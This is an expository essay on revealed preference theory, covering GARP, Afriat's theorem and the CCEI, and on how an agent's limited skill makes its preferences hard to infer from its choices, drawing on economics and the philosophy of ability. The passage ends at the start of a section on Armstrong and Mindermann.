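# Inferring an agent's preferences from its choices when skill limits what it can do

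## How economists read preferences from choices

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from what they choose. When a person takes one option and could have taken others, an observer infers that the person preferred the chosen one. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 for shoppers who spend money at known prices. Economists have since applied it to insurance, household bargaining and marriage, because it doesn't require access to the chooser's mind. It does require the observer to know what else the chooser could have done. For a shopper, prices and a budget usually determine that. For an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, the options also depend on the agent's skill, which the observer seldom knows.

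Suppose an experimenter offers an agent two objects, X and Y, over many trials, and the agent ends up with X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time. It may prefer X and occasionally make a mistake. Or it may prefer Y and try for it every time, but usually fail and settle for X. Both explanations fit the results, so we can't tell from the results alone which object the agent prefers.

### Preferences, menus and feasible sets

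In economics, a preference is a ranking of options. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, require the ranking to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the chooser ranks at least one of them at least as high as the other. It is transitive if a chooser who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all still represents the same preference. Economists say that a person maximises utility when the person chooses the top-ranked option available, whether or not the person calculates anything.

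The menu is every option that the experimenter or the environment offers, and the feasible set is every option that the chooser could actually have taken at the moment of choice. If a restaurant's menu lists twenty dishes and the kitchen has run out of six, the feasible set is the remaining fourteen. In consumer theory, the feasible set is called the budget set and depends only on prices and income. It contains every bundle (a list of quantities, one for each good) that costs no more than the buyer has to spend. With 6 to spend and prices of 1 and 2, the buyer can afford six units of the first good, three of the second, two of each, or any cheaper bundle.

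An observer can learn about preferences from a choice only by comparing it with the other feasible options. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) describes the two extremes. Someone who picks from the whole list of alternatives shows that they prefer the chosen one to all the others, while someone who has only one option shows nothing about their preferences. A person who loves X and a person who detests X will both take X when nothing else is available, so the choice can't distinguish between them. In the puzzle, every trial in which Y was out of reach was of this kind, and the record doesn't rule out that the whole 80% consists of such trials.

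Econometricians would describe the agent's preference as unidentified. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines identification as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would have produced the same data. A preference is identified when the data and the stated assumptions together leave no other preference that fits equally well. Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix a failure of identification. For example, ten thousand picks from a set with only one option reveal no more about the agent's preference than a single pick does.

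In a middle case, called partial identification, the data rule out some rankings but leave several possible. Suppose there are three alternatives, and the observer knows only that the chooser picked from at least two of them. The chosen alternative might be the chooser's favourite, or the second favourite if the favourite was missing. It cannot be the worst, because the chooser would have preferred any other available alternative. Barseghyan and colleagues generalise this reasoning. They assume a minimum number of available alternatives and keep every description of preferences that could have generated the observed choices under some pattern of availability. They call the set of these descriptions the sharp identification region. If the assumed minimum is one, the region excludes nothing.

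Barseghyan and colleagues then applied the method to the deductibles that households chose for car collision insurance, where a lower deductible means less risk but a higher premium. Earlier research on such choices had produced estimates of risk aversion that many economists found implausibly high. The method could fit the data with low risk aversion if some households had chosen from fewer deductibles than the insurer offered. The choices of more than three in four households could be explained only by such a shortened list. Because nobody observed these lists, the result shows that low risk aversion and shortened lists can account for the data, but not that they did. Still, an estimate of risk aversion can depend heavily on which options the analyst assumes people had.

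### From the weak axiom to GARP

This problem doesn't arise in Samuelson's setting, because prices and spending fix the feasible set. If a buyer takes bundle A at prices where bundle B would have cost no more, the buyer could have afforded B but passed it over. Economists say the buyer has revealed a preference for A over B. If B would have cost strictly less, the revealed preference is strict.

Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), a buyer who reveals a preference for A over B on one occasion should not reveal a preference for B over A on another. The axiom assumes that the buyer has the same ranking on both occasions and that only prices and spending limited the purchase. In this early form, it also assumes that each budget set has a single best bundle. Otherwise, a buyer who finds A and B equally good could violate the axiom by choosing A one day and B another, even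 though the buyer's ranking had not changed.

WARP compares choices only two at a time, so a buyer can satisfy it and still reveal preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a buyer purchases one unit of one of three goods each day. On Monday the buyer chooses the first good at a price of 2, when the second costs 1 and the third costs 3. On Tuesday the buyer chooses the second at 2, when the third costs 1 and the first costs 3. On Wednesday the buyer chooses the third at 2, when the first costs 1 and the second costs 3. No two of these choices contradict each other directly, but together they rank the first good above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. To count this as a mistake, the observer has to assume that preferences are transitive, an assumption that is not part of WARP.

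Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), which excludes cycles of any length. He also showed that a buyer whose demand satisfies SARP behaves just like someone who maximises some utility function, so no stronger test of utility maximisation exists. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, note that Samuelson's and Houthakker's results both assume the observer knows the buyer's entire demand function, that is, what the buyer would purchase at every combination of prices and income. Real observers have only a finite list of purchases.

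SARP also assumes a single best bundle. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) drops this assumption and allows ties. A buyer violates GARP when a chain of revealed preferences leads from A through other bundles to Z, and the buyer has also revealed a *strict* preference for Z over A. A cycle with even one strict link is a contradiction, but if every link could be a tie, the buyer may find all the bundles in it equally good. Dziewulski and colleagues report that when there are only two goods, a version of WARP that tolerates ties is equivalent to GARP, so checking pairs of bundles is enough.

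In the simplest kind of violation, a buyer faces prices (1, 2) and buys (0, 3), meaning none of the first good and three of the second. Later the same buyer faces prices (2, 1) and buys (3, 0).

| Prices | Cost of (0, 3) | Cost of (3, 0) | Bundle bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 6 | 3 | (0, 3) |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 6 | (3, 0) |

Each time, the buyer chose the more expensive good, paying 6 for one bundle when the other would have cost 3. The buyer has therefore revealed a strict preference for (0, 3) over (3, 0), and later the reverse, so GARP fails.

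### Afriat's theorem

The two purchases in the table do not by themselves prove that the buyer fails to maximise utility. For a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles, any purchase is a best choice, including these two. A utility function that gives every bundle the same number therefore fits every possible data set. Unless economists add an assumption, no purchase can count as evidence against utility maximisation.

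The usual addition is local nonsatiation, the assumption that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. This is weaker than assuming that more is always better, since the better bundle might contain a bit less of something. It rules out indifference between the bundle a buyer chooses and a strictly cheaper one. Suppose the buyer took A when B cost strictly less. Then the buyer could also have afforded any bundle close enough to B, and by local nonsatiation one of these is better than B. The buyer chose A over that bundle, so A is at least as good as it and therefore strictly better than B.

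In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that, with this assumption in place, GARP exhausts the content of utility maximisation for a finite list of purchases. In the form that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the theorem has four statements, which are all true of a given list or all false of it:

1. Some locally nonsatiated preference ranks every purchase at the top of its budget set.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
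3. Each purchase *t* can be given a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function ranks every purchase at the top of its budget set.

In the third statement, xₜ is the bundle the buyer chose at prices pₜ, and pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle *s* would have cost than bundle *t* at those prices. Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret uₜ as the utility of bundle *t* and λₜ as the value to the buyer of one more unit of money at the time. The inequality then means that bundle *s* can be better than bundle *t* by at most the value of the extra money needed to buy it. If bundle *s* would have been cheaper, it must be worse by at least the value of the money saved.

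In the table, with (0, 3) as purchase 1 and (3, 0) as purchase 2, the bundle not bought was 3 cheaper each time than the one bought. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. So no utility numbers satisfy the inequalities, which agrees with the purchases failing GARP.

Suppose the buyer instead takes (6, 0) at prices (1, 2) and (0, 6) at prices (2, 1), spending everything on the cheaper good both times. Each bundle would have cost 12 at the other prices, more than the 6 the buyer had to spend. The inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 6λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 6λ₂, which hold when both u's are 0 and both λs are 1. Afriat's construction also gives an explicit utility function. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest value, over all purchases *t*, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ). Here this is the cost of the bundle at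 whichever of the two price lists makes it cheaper, minus 6. A buyer with 6 to spend at either price list can't get a utility above zero, and both purchases give exactly zero, so both were best choices.

This function need not be the buyer's actual utility function. A buyer who simply wants as many units as possible of either good would have made the same two purchases. The two functions can rank bundles differently when the buyer never had a chance to choose one of them. For example, (2, 3) costs 8 at one price list and 7 at the other, so it scores 1 on Afriat's function and beats (6, 0), which scores 0. A buyer who counts units prefers (6, 0), because it has six units and (2, 3) has five. The data establish that the buyer ranks (6, 0) at least as high as everything that 6 would have bought at prices (1, 2), but beyond that they only partially identify the preference. Passing GARP shows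 that some sensible preference fits the buyer's choices, and typically a great many do.

The hard part of the proof is getting from GARP to the inequalities, and Dziewulski and colleagues give a version that uses few mathematical tools. They sort the purchases into tiers, with those that no other purchase strictly beats, directly or through a chain of comparisons, at the top. They give the top tier a utility of zero. Working downwards, they give each later tier a utility low enough to satisfy every comparison with the tiers above it, and choose each λ large enough to satisfy the comparisons in the other direction. They use GARP only to guarantee that, for any two purchases in the same tier, neither would have been strictly cheaper when the buyer took the other.

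Oddly, the theorem's first and last statements are equivalent. Any purchases that fit a merely nonsatiated preference also fit a continuous, concave one in which more is always better. So no list of purchases from ordinary budget sets can show whether a buyer's preferences have these properties, and economists can assume them without making the data harder to fit.

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, turned these ideas into a practical procedure. It tests whether purchases fit utility maximisation, recovers as much as possible of the underlying preference and forecasts demand, all without assuming a particular formula for utility. For each purchase, the test lists the other purchased bundles that would have cost no more at the time. It then follows these lists from bundle to bundle to find every chain, which a standard algorithm does quickly. GARP fails if a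 chain runs from bundle *t* to bundle *s* and *t* would have been strictly cheaper than *s* when the buyer took *s*. Otherwise, GARP holds. The procedure applies to any chooser whose prices and purchases an observer can record, and researchers have since run it on language models.

Varian's test assumes that goods can be bought in any quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a buyer who can take only whole units. At prices (3, 2) this buyer takes one unit of the first good, and at (2, 3) one unit of the second. Each time the other good was cheaper, so GARP fails as it did in the table. Yet a buyer who cares only about the number of units would be content with both purchases, because 3 was enough for only one unit of either good and the leftover money had no use. With whole units there is no slightly different bundle to buy instead, so a cheaper option need not be a worse one. Polisson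 and Quah (2013) showed that GARP becomes a valid requirement again if the buyer can also spend leftover money on some divisible good, even one the observer never sees. An agent that picks between two objects faces a choice much more like the whole-unit case than the textbook one.

### Scoring a near miss

GARP is a yes-or-no condition, and people often violate it. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014) in which 154 people each chose among three goods on 50 different budgets. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP over all 50 choices. This does not show that the other 134 had no preferences, so economists measure how severe the violations are, most commonly with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat also devised.

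The CCEI uses a stricter test for when a purchase reveals a preference. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, buying A reveals a preference for A over B only if B would have cost at most *e* times what the buyer paid for A. The preference is strict only if B would have cost less than that. When *e* is 1, these are the ordinary definitions. As *e* falls, fewer comparisons count and cycles break up. The CCEI is the highest *e* at which the data satisfy GARP (more precisely, the upper limit of such values), so it is 1 when the data satisfy GARP under the ordinary definitions.

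In the table, each purchase cost 6 and the rejected bundle would have cost 3. The comparison is strict whenever 3 is less than 6*e*, so the choices violate GARP at every *e* above 0.5. At *e* = 0.5, both comparisons still count but neither is strict. The buyer might then find the two bundles equally good, so GARP holds and the CCEI is 0.5. A buyer who cares only about the number of units fits the data at that level, having paid 6 for three units when three units were on sale for 3. In general, one minus the CCEI measures the share of spending that the buyer wasted, assuming the buyer has a stable preference.

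The 154 people in the experiment had an average CCEI of 0.870, so most of them came fairly close to consistency. This figure is hard to interpret because one careless choice among fifty can lower it. The index applies a single allowance to the whole record, large enough to break the cycle that requires the largest allowance. Varian later proposed a separate allowance for each purchase. In the table, applying an allowance just under 0.5 to only one of the two purchases removes the contradiction. Aguiar and Kashaev also cite Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found that the CCEI depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the measurement, which makes it an unreliable basis for describing a person's character as a decision maker.

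A good score can also mislead, because some sets of budgets hardly test anything. Take the two budgets from the table and a buyer who splits the money between the goods at random, with every split equally likely. This buyer violates GARP only if they spend less than a third of the money on the cheaper good both times, which happens one time in nine, so eight in nine such buyers would pass. The power of the test is the chance that a random chooser fails it, which is about 0.11 here. The measure goes back to Bronars (1987). Demuynck and Hjertstrand recommend interpreting pass rates in light of this power, and they describe an index of predictive success, which is the share of people who pass minus the share of random choosers who would pass. If 90% of a group passed on these two budgets, the index would be about 0.01, and the observer would have learned next to nothing about the group.

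### When the observer has the wrong feasible set

The theory doesn't depend on money, and Richter (1966) stated it for arbitrary sets of options. The observer records which options in each set the chooser finds acceptable. Each acceptable option is revealed to be preferred to every other option in the set, and the preference is strict if the other option was unacceptable. Some ranking accounts for the whole record exactly when these preferences form no cycle with a strict link in it. Richter's version requires the observer to know every option that the chooser would accept, whereas Afriat's requires only the one that the buyer took.

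Taken literally, Richter's theory implies that the agent is indifferent between X and Y, because it sometimes chooses each and so finds both acceptable. Few people would accept that as an explanation of why it chooses X 80% of the time. Random utility models explain the split better. They draw a new utility function from a fixed distribution on each trial, and the 80% is the probability of drawing one that ranks X above Y. Kitamura and Stoye (2018) worked out how to test such models on budget data. But both Richter's theory and random utility models assume that X and Y were feasible on every trial.

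That kind of assumption could be wrong in the worked example. Suppose the buyer shops at a market stall that had sold out of the first good on the first day and of the second good on the second day. With 6 to spend each day, the most it could buy was three units of the second good on the first day and three units of the first good on the second, at 2 per unit. These are the two purchases in the table, and anyone who wanted more of each good would have made them. The buyer's preferences are consistent, but an observer who works from the price list will still compute a CCEI of 0.5 and report that the buyer wasted half the money.

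A violation of GARP is therefore evidence that the buyer lacks a stable preference or that the observer is wrong about what the buyer could have had, but the test cannot distinguish between the two. An error about the feasible set may also not produce a contradiction. An observer who saw only the first day would find no cycle and would conclude, with a perfect score, that the buyer prefers three units of the second good to three of the first. The observer could correct this mistake by visiting the stall, but has no equivalent check when an option is missing because the chooser lacked the skill to take it.

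## What counts as feasible for an agent with limited skill

A chess novice has a forced mate in three, meaning that the right moves would give checkmate by his third move, whatever his opponent replies. The moves are legal and physically easy to make, but he doesn't see the mate, captures a pawn instead and eventually loses. To learn anything about his preferences from the capture, an observer has to decide whether the mate was in his feasible set, that is, whether he could have played it. That depends on what "could" means, and it has at least four possible meanings here.

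### Four readings of the missed mate

The simplest reading counts every action that the environment permits as feasible, which amounts to assuming that the agent has no skill limit (a restriction on its options that comes from its own abilities). An observer needs only the rules of chess to apply this reading to the novice. He had perhaps thirty legal moves, including the winning one, so capturing the pawn would show that he preferred a pawn to a win. The same reasoning implies that everyone who ever lost a winning position wanted something else more than they wanted to win.

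A narrower reading counts only the outcomes that the agent can bring about reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, because it happened, but not the intentional ability, because they had no control over the result. Anthony Kenny's example is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. If hitting the bull counted as one of this player's options, we would have to interpret every other throw as a choice to miss. Jaster (2020) holds that an agent can do something if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to. The novice presumably intends to win whenever he plays and seldom finds a mate in three, so by this standard the mate was not feasible for him.

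Kenny also points out that a person can pick a card that is either red or black on request without being able to pick a red one on request or a black one on request. Similarly, the agent that ended up with X in 80% of trials and Y in 20% might always be able to get one of the two objects but have no control over which. In that case it can reliably bring about only "X or Y", and the 80% reflects how the experimenter laid out the objects and is not evidence of the agent's preference.

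Other philosophers are less quick to conclude that the novice couldn't have mated. Mandelkern and colleagues (2017) hold that an agent can do something if there is a "practically available" action that would accomplish it if the agent tried it. If the novice tried to play the winning moves, one after another, he would mate. So whether he could have mated depends on whether those moves were practically available to him when he didn't know which ones they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mandelkern and colleagues don't reduce practical availability to anything simpler.

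The encyclopedia also separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player with no racket or ball has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability. Likewise, a strong chess player with four seconds on the clock may be good at finding checkmates but unable to find the one on the board. Inferring a preference from a choice depends on specific ability, because the relevant alternatives are the things the agent could have done at that moment.

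Computer scientists have tended to look past the single move to the program that produces it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define feasibility for a whole policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and Agent(l, M) the policy that results from running program l on it. Then

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }.

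A feasible policy has to deliver each action on time. A program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually choose the right chess move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. The perfect policy for tournament chess therefore isn't feasible on any ordinary computer. Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs a program with the highest expected value, across the environments it will face, of any in L_M, the set of programs its machine M can run. Such a program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must score best.

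In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should allow for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's agent as using the best line of thought for each decision, and they object that finding that line can itself take a huge amount of computation. Suppose a chess novice has a mate available, and some train of thought short enough for his clock leads straight to it. If feasibility meant only that such a train of thought exists, the mate would count as feasible for him, even though he had no way of knowing where to look. Russell and Subramanian instead consider how a program searches across all the positions it meets, rather than treating each decision separately, and even the best program for a given machine may miss some mates.

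On this reading, a policy that finds mates in three is probably feasible for the novice's kind of machine, because people with brains much like his learn to find them. But that shows what he could learn to do, and the observer of a single game wants to know what he can do now.

The last reading draws no boundary between feasible and infeasible behaviour. Harder behaviour takes more effort, and the agent weighs that effort against the gain. The novice could have found the mate with an hour's thought or a month's study, but it wasn't worth that much to him. Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues build a market model of this kind in *How computational complexity can restore general equilibrium in markets with indivisible goods*. Prices in their model make it hard to work out which affordable bundle is best, and people with the same preferences buy different things because they put in different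 amounts of effort.

Two theorems of Russell and Subramanian show how a hard limit on time differs from a penalty for using it. Both concern an agent that can use any of several decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. If there is a fixed deadline, the best procedure is the highest-quality one that finishes in time. If each unit of time carries a fixed penalty, the best procedure is the one with the highest quality after subtracting the total penalty. The table applies this to a chess player with three ways of choosing a move, using invented numbers and a penalty of 0.03 per minute.

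| Procedure | Minutes | Value | Value minus cost | Doubled value | Doubled value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick glance | 1 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Check the forcing moves | 5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Full search | 20 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 1.20 |

At ordinary stakes, a player with a ten-minute deadline and a player who has no deadline but pays for time both check the forcing moves, so an observer can't tell them apart. When the prize doubles, the player with the deadline still checks the forcing moves, because nothing better fits into ten minutes, while the player who pays for time switches to the full search. Economists have developed formal tests based on this difference, which require data from more than one level of incentive.

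### Options that the agent doubts

None of these readings takes into account what the agent believes about its own abilities, but those beliefs matter. In an example from Hedden's philosophy thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), Jane is hiking and comes to a fast creek that is mid-thigh deep. She is able to ford it, and getting across would be best by her own standards, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden argues that it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not crossing. For the same reason, an observer who sees her turn back shouldn't conclude that she would rather be at home than on the other side.

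Hedden then imagines a double of Jane who has exactly the same beliefs and desires but couldn't in fact cross her own creek. If both turn back, an observer who defines the feasible set by actual ability will infer that Jane prefers going home but will infer nothing from her double's turning back, although the two women want the same things and turned back for the same reason.

Hedden concludes that a theory of options must meet three conditions. The agent must be able to take each option, must believe that she can, and must have the same options as anyone else with the same beliefs and desires. He proposes that options are decisions. Jane can't be sure of getting across the creek, but she can decide to try. Part of the argument concerns how expected utility is calculated, which is by averaging over the outcomes that might follow if the agent performs the act. If the act is "ford the creek",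 which entails getting across, the calculation leaves out the outcomes in which the water sweeps her away, because they have zero probability. It includes them if the act is "try to ford the creek".

*What are our options? (again)*, a blog post on the same example, objects that Hedden wrongly attributes the definition he refutes to the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis. The objection has some merit, because Hedden himself quotes Jeffrey describing an option, to a first approximation, as something the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be, and Jane isn't sure of getting across. But the example doesn't depend on who held the refuted view.

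I think Hedden's answer is the best available for an agent at the moment of choice. An observer can adapt it by treating the options as the attempts the agent could make and valuing each attempt by what the agent expects to come of it. Treating the options as the outcomes the agent can reliably bring about is a good shortcut when attempts nearly always succeed or nearly always fail and the agent knows which. But Hedden's answer requires the observer to know the agent's beliefs about its abilities, and those beliefs are as hard to observe as the abilities themselves.

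### How skill differs from a budget

Limited skill differs from a shopper's budget because an agent may know less than the observer about what it can do, may succeed at a task only some of the time, and may be better at pursuing some goals than others. A shopper can read the prices as well as the observer can, each bundle is either affordable or not, and the same money buys whichever good the shopper likes.

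Skill usually works only some of the time. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, so a single miss doesn't show that she couldn't have made it, or that she wasn't trying. Suppose an agent can take X for certain or try for Y, and that trying for Y succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Let nothing be worth 0, X be worth 1 and Y be worth 3, where these numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. An agent that maximises expected value tries for Y only if *p* is more than 1/3. When *p* is 0.2, the agent takes X every time, although it would much rather have Y.

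The agent may also misjudge its skill, as Jane did, and it acts on its own estimate of *p*. Suppose Y is worth three times as much to the agent as X, and the true chance is 0.5, but the agent believes it is 0.2 and so takes X. An observer who knows the true chance and assumes the agent does too will conclude that Y is worth at most twice as much to the agent as X. Overconfidence misleads the observer in the other direction. If the true chance is 0.2 and an overconfident agent keeps trying for Y, it will seem to value Y at least five times as much as X.

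Skill may depend on the preference that the observer is trying to infer. People practise what they enjoy, and developers train AI agents on the tasks they want done. Imagine a hundred agents that can all take X, of which fifty prefer X and fifty prefer Y. Forty of those that prefer Y have learned to get it, as have ten of those that prefer X. An observer sets aside every agent that can't get Y and studies the remaining fifty. Forty of them choose Y, so the observer reports that 80% of agents prefer Y, when the true figure is 50%. The insurance study by Barseghyan and colleagues avoids this error because its method allows any relationship between households' preferences and the deductibles they choose from. Researchers who want a single estimate often assume that preferences and available options are independent, given what they can observe about each person.

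Sometimes an observer can't tell a preference from a skill limit. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The man would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to make that choice. Lehrer used the case against the theory that being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried. The case is also a problem for inferring preferences, because the aversion looks like both a very strong preference and a skill limit. A program that has learned never to make a certain kind of move presents the same difficulty.

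### Choosing an action and arriving at a policy

An observer can also confuse a trained agent's choices with the selection of its policy during training. A deployed agent chooses among the attempts it can make with its current skill. Training adjusts a program until it scores well, and so selects one policy from all those it could have reached. An observer can compare that policy with the others, much as an economist compares a purchase with the other bundles the buyer could have chosen. But this comparison is evidence about what the training rewarded, and the agent may have had no part in the selection. Russell and Subramanian separate the two by defining the utility function as part of the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it.

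Suppose a chess program never sacrifices its queen. If its training included many positions in which a sacrifice won, and could have produced a program that sacrifices when it should, then the habit is evidence that something in the training rewarded keeping the queen. If such positions never came up, the program may simply have had no chance to learn the sacrifice. In either case, we still don't know whether the finished program finds winning sacrifices and rejects them.

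Feasible(M) includes every policy that some program on the machine would produce, even if no training procedure would ever find that program. The novice could not find the mate at the board, but he might be able to after a month of lessons, and a brain like his could almost certainly learn to find it. Someone who says that he would have found the mate if he had really cared about winning means that he would have taken lessons. To support that claim, they would need to know what lessons he could have had and what he would have given up to take them.

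### What a fixed limit can excuse

A skill limit might seem to excuse the buyer who violated GARP by purchasing (0, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 0) at prices (2, 1), with 6 to spend each time. Suppose the buyer can handle only the bundles in a set K, perhaps because it can carry only so much. On each occasion, the feasible bundles are then the affordable ones in K.

If K never changes, it must contain both (0, 3) and (3, 0), because the buyer took each of them. Each would have cost only 3 when the buyer took the other, so the buyer could have had either one on both occasions. The observer can still conclude that the buyer ranks each bundle at least as high as the other. In any record of choices, a fixed limit contains every option the observer has seen the agent take, so it can't remove a comparison between two such options.

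A skill limit can, however, stop the comparisons from being strict. They were strict only because local nonsatiation guarantees a better affordable bundle close to the cheaper one, and with a skill limit, all the better bundles nearby may lie outside K. Suppose the buyer wants as many units as possible but can carry only three. Then (0, 3) and (3, 0) are equally good and no feasible bundle is better, so the buyer may choose the more expensive one without preferring it.

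So a fixed limit excuses the violation only if the buyer is exactly indifferent between the two bundles. It doesn't excuse the violation if the buyer has any use for the 3 it could have saved, because the cheaper bundle plus the 3 would then be better than the more expensive bundle.

A fixed limit also hides some preferences completely. Suppose there are five options, the agent can reach three of them, and the observer has learned exactly how it ranks those three. Twenty of the 120 ways to rank five options without ties agree with what the observer knows. More data won't reduce that number, because the agent can never choose the other two options. One of them might be its favourite. If its skill later improves and it starts choosing that option, an observer could easily mistake this for a change in its goals.

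### Limits that vary

If K can change between observations, every possible record of choices is consistent with every preference, because K could contain only the chosen option each time. For example, if K contains only (0, 3) on the first occasion and only (3, 0) on the second, the buyer had no alternative either time, and the violation disappears.

Varying skill is therefore a useful explanation only if we restrict how the skill can vary. One natural restriction is that the agent can gain skills but never lose them. The buyer could then handle on the second occasion whatever it could handle on the first, so it could have taken (0, 3) the second time and preferred (3, 0). It may not have been able to handle (3, 0) the first time, so the two choices are consistent. If prices return to (1, 2), this account predicts that the buyer will not go back to (0, 3), because it can now handle (3, 0)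 and afford it. If it does go back, growing skill can't explain its choices, unless it finds the two bundles equally good.

Another approach restricts how the limit changes from one menu to the next. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI agent that may overlook items on the menu or add items that aren't there, and then recommends its favourite from the result. For example, a person asks for the most interesting paper in the economics literature on political polarization, and the agent returns one from a political science journal. Kops and Tsakas assume only that if one menu contains another, the agent's version of the larger menu contains its version of the smaller one.

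An agent's choices reveal some of its preferences if its version of a menu always contains its version of any smaller menu within it. Suppose the agent picks Y from a small menu and X from a larger menu that contains the small one. Then Y was also in the agent's version of the larger menu, and the agent preferred X. The model can be tested, because preferences inferred in this way must not form a cycle. But the inferred preferences are often incomplete. In one example with three options, the choices establish that the agent ranks x above y but leave open where z belongs, so the agent's recommendations could all suit a person whose preferences differ from its own. A stronger assumption is that the agent's version of one menu contains its version of another exactly when the first menu really contains the second. Under this assumption, the choices determine both the agent's preferences and how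 it reads each menu.

Even the weaker assumption can fail when skill is the limit. The novice might find the checkmate if a teacher pointed to two moves and asked which was better, but miss it among thirty. An option can be feasible for him on a small menu and stop being feasible when more options are added.

Barseghyan and colleagues show that their method also works when the agent may have only one option, provided the researcher knows an upper limit, less than 1, on the probability of this. The closer that limit is to 1, the less the researcher can learn from the choices.

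### When the limit is on computation

For a machine, the most obvious skill limit is computing power, and economists have asked whether such a limit would show up in purchase data. In *The complexity of the consumer problem*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) point out that when goods come in whole units, choosing the best affordable bundle is NP-hard, which means that the time every known exact method needs in the hardest cases grows explosively with the size of the problem. They think it unlikely that a person could solve the problem optimally, and suggest that households may cope by copying one another. One might therefore expect some purchases to satisfy GARP even though no buyer with limited computing power could have chosen them.

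*A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2011; exact statement in the 2010 working paper of the same title) proves that a data set is consistent with some utility-maximising consumer if and only if it is consistent with one whose utility function can be maximised in strongly polynomial time. Strongly polynomial time means, roughly, that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, however large the prices and incomes are. *Complexity and economics* (2011), by the same authors, adds that this utility function is easy to maximise in every budget set, including ones the observer never saw.

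Finding the best affordable bundle is computationally hard for some utility functions. But Echenique, Golovin and Wierman showed that at least one of the many utility functions that fit a finite list of purchases is always easy to maximise. When goods are divisible, Afriat's construction already gives such a function, because a computer can quickly find the affordable bundle that maximises it.

Passing GARP is therefore no evidence of great computing power. The buyer may have solved a hard problem, or an easy one that has the same answers on the observed days. Buyers solving these two problems could choose differently on the next budget. The purchases in the two-price example still fail GARP, however much computing power the buyer has. The theorem also assumes that the consumer always finds the best bundle in the whole budget set, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose limits put some of those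 bundles out of reach.

Computing limits do matter when the observer sees choices from a much richer collection of menus. *Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2023) considers an investor who chooses among risky assets. She faces every possible pair of portfolios, as well as menus from which she picks each asset separately. Suppose she treats all assets alike, is perfectly consistent with maximising expected utility, and always decides within a reasonable time. If P and NP differ, as is widely conjectured (that is, if some problems whose answers are quick to check have no quick method of solution), her utility must be a sum of separate terms, one for each asset. She therefore decides about each asset without considering the others. She might still care a great deal about her total income but be unable to choose consistently on that basis in the time she has, so an observer who inferred from her choices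 that she doesn't care could be wrong.

Such an investor might do better by being inconsistent. Camara shows that, for many objectives, a decision-maker with limited computing power can't both guarantee herself some fixed fraction of the best possible payoff and make choices consistent with maximising any expected utility function. If she gives up consistency, some methods guarantee her at least half of the best possible payoff. So an agent can fail a consistency test because it is pursuing a definite goal sensibly within its limits.

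## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from skill

Even an observer who knew what an agent would do in every situation it could meet couldn't tell what the agent wants without knowing how well it pursues its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a precise version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

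Their setting comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. An environment consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A policy, written π, specifies how the agent acts in each state. A reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. A perfect chess player's planner would return the best possible play for any reward function, while a novice's would return something worse.

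A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the agent if p(R) = π, meaning that together they produce exactly the agent's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more data would not help.

### Every goal fits every policy

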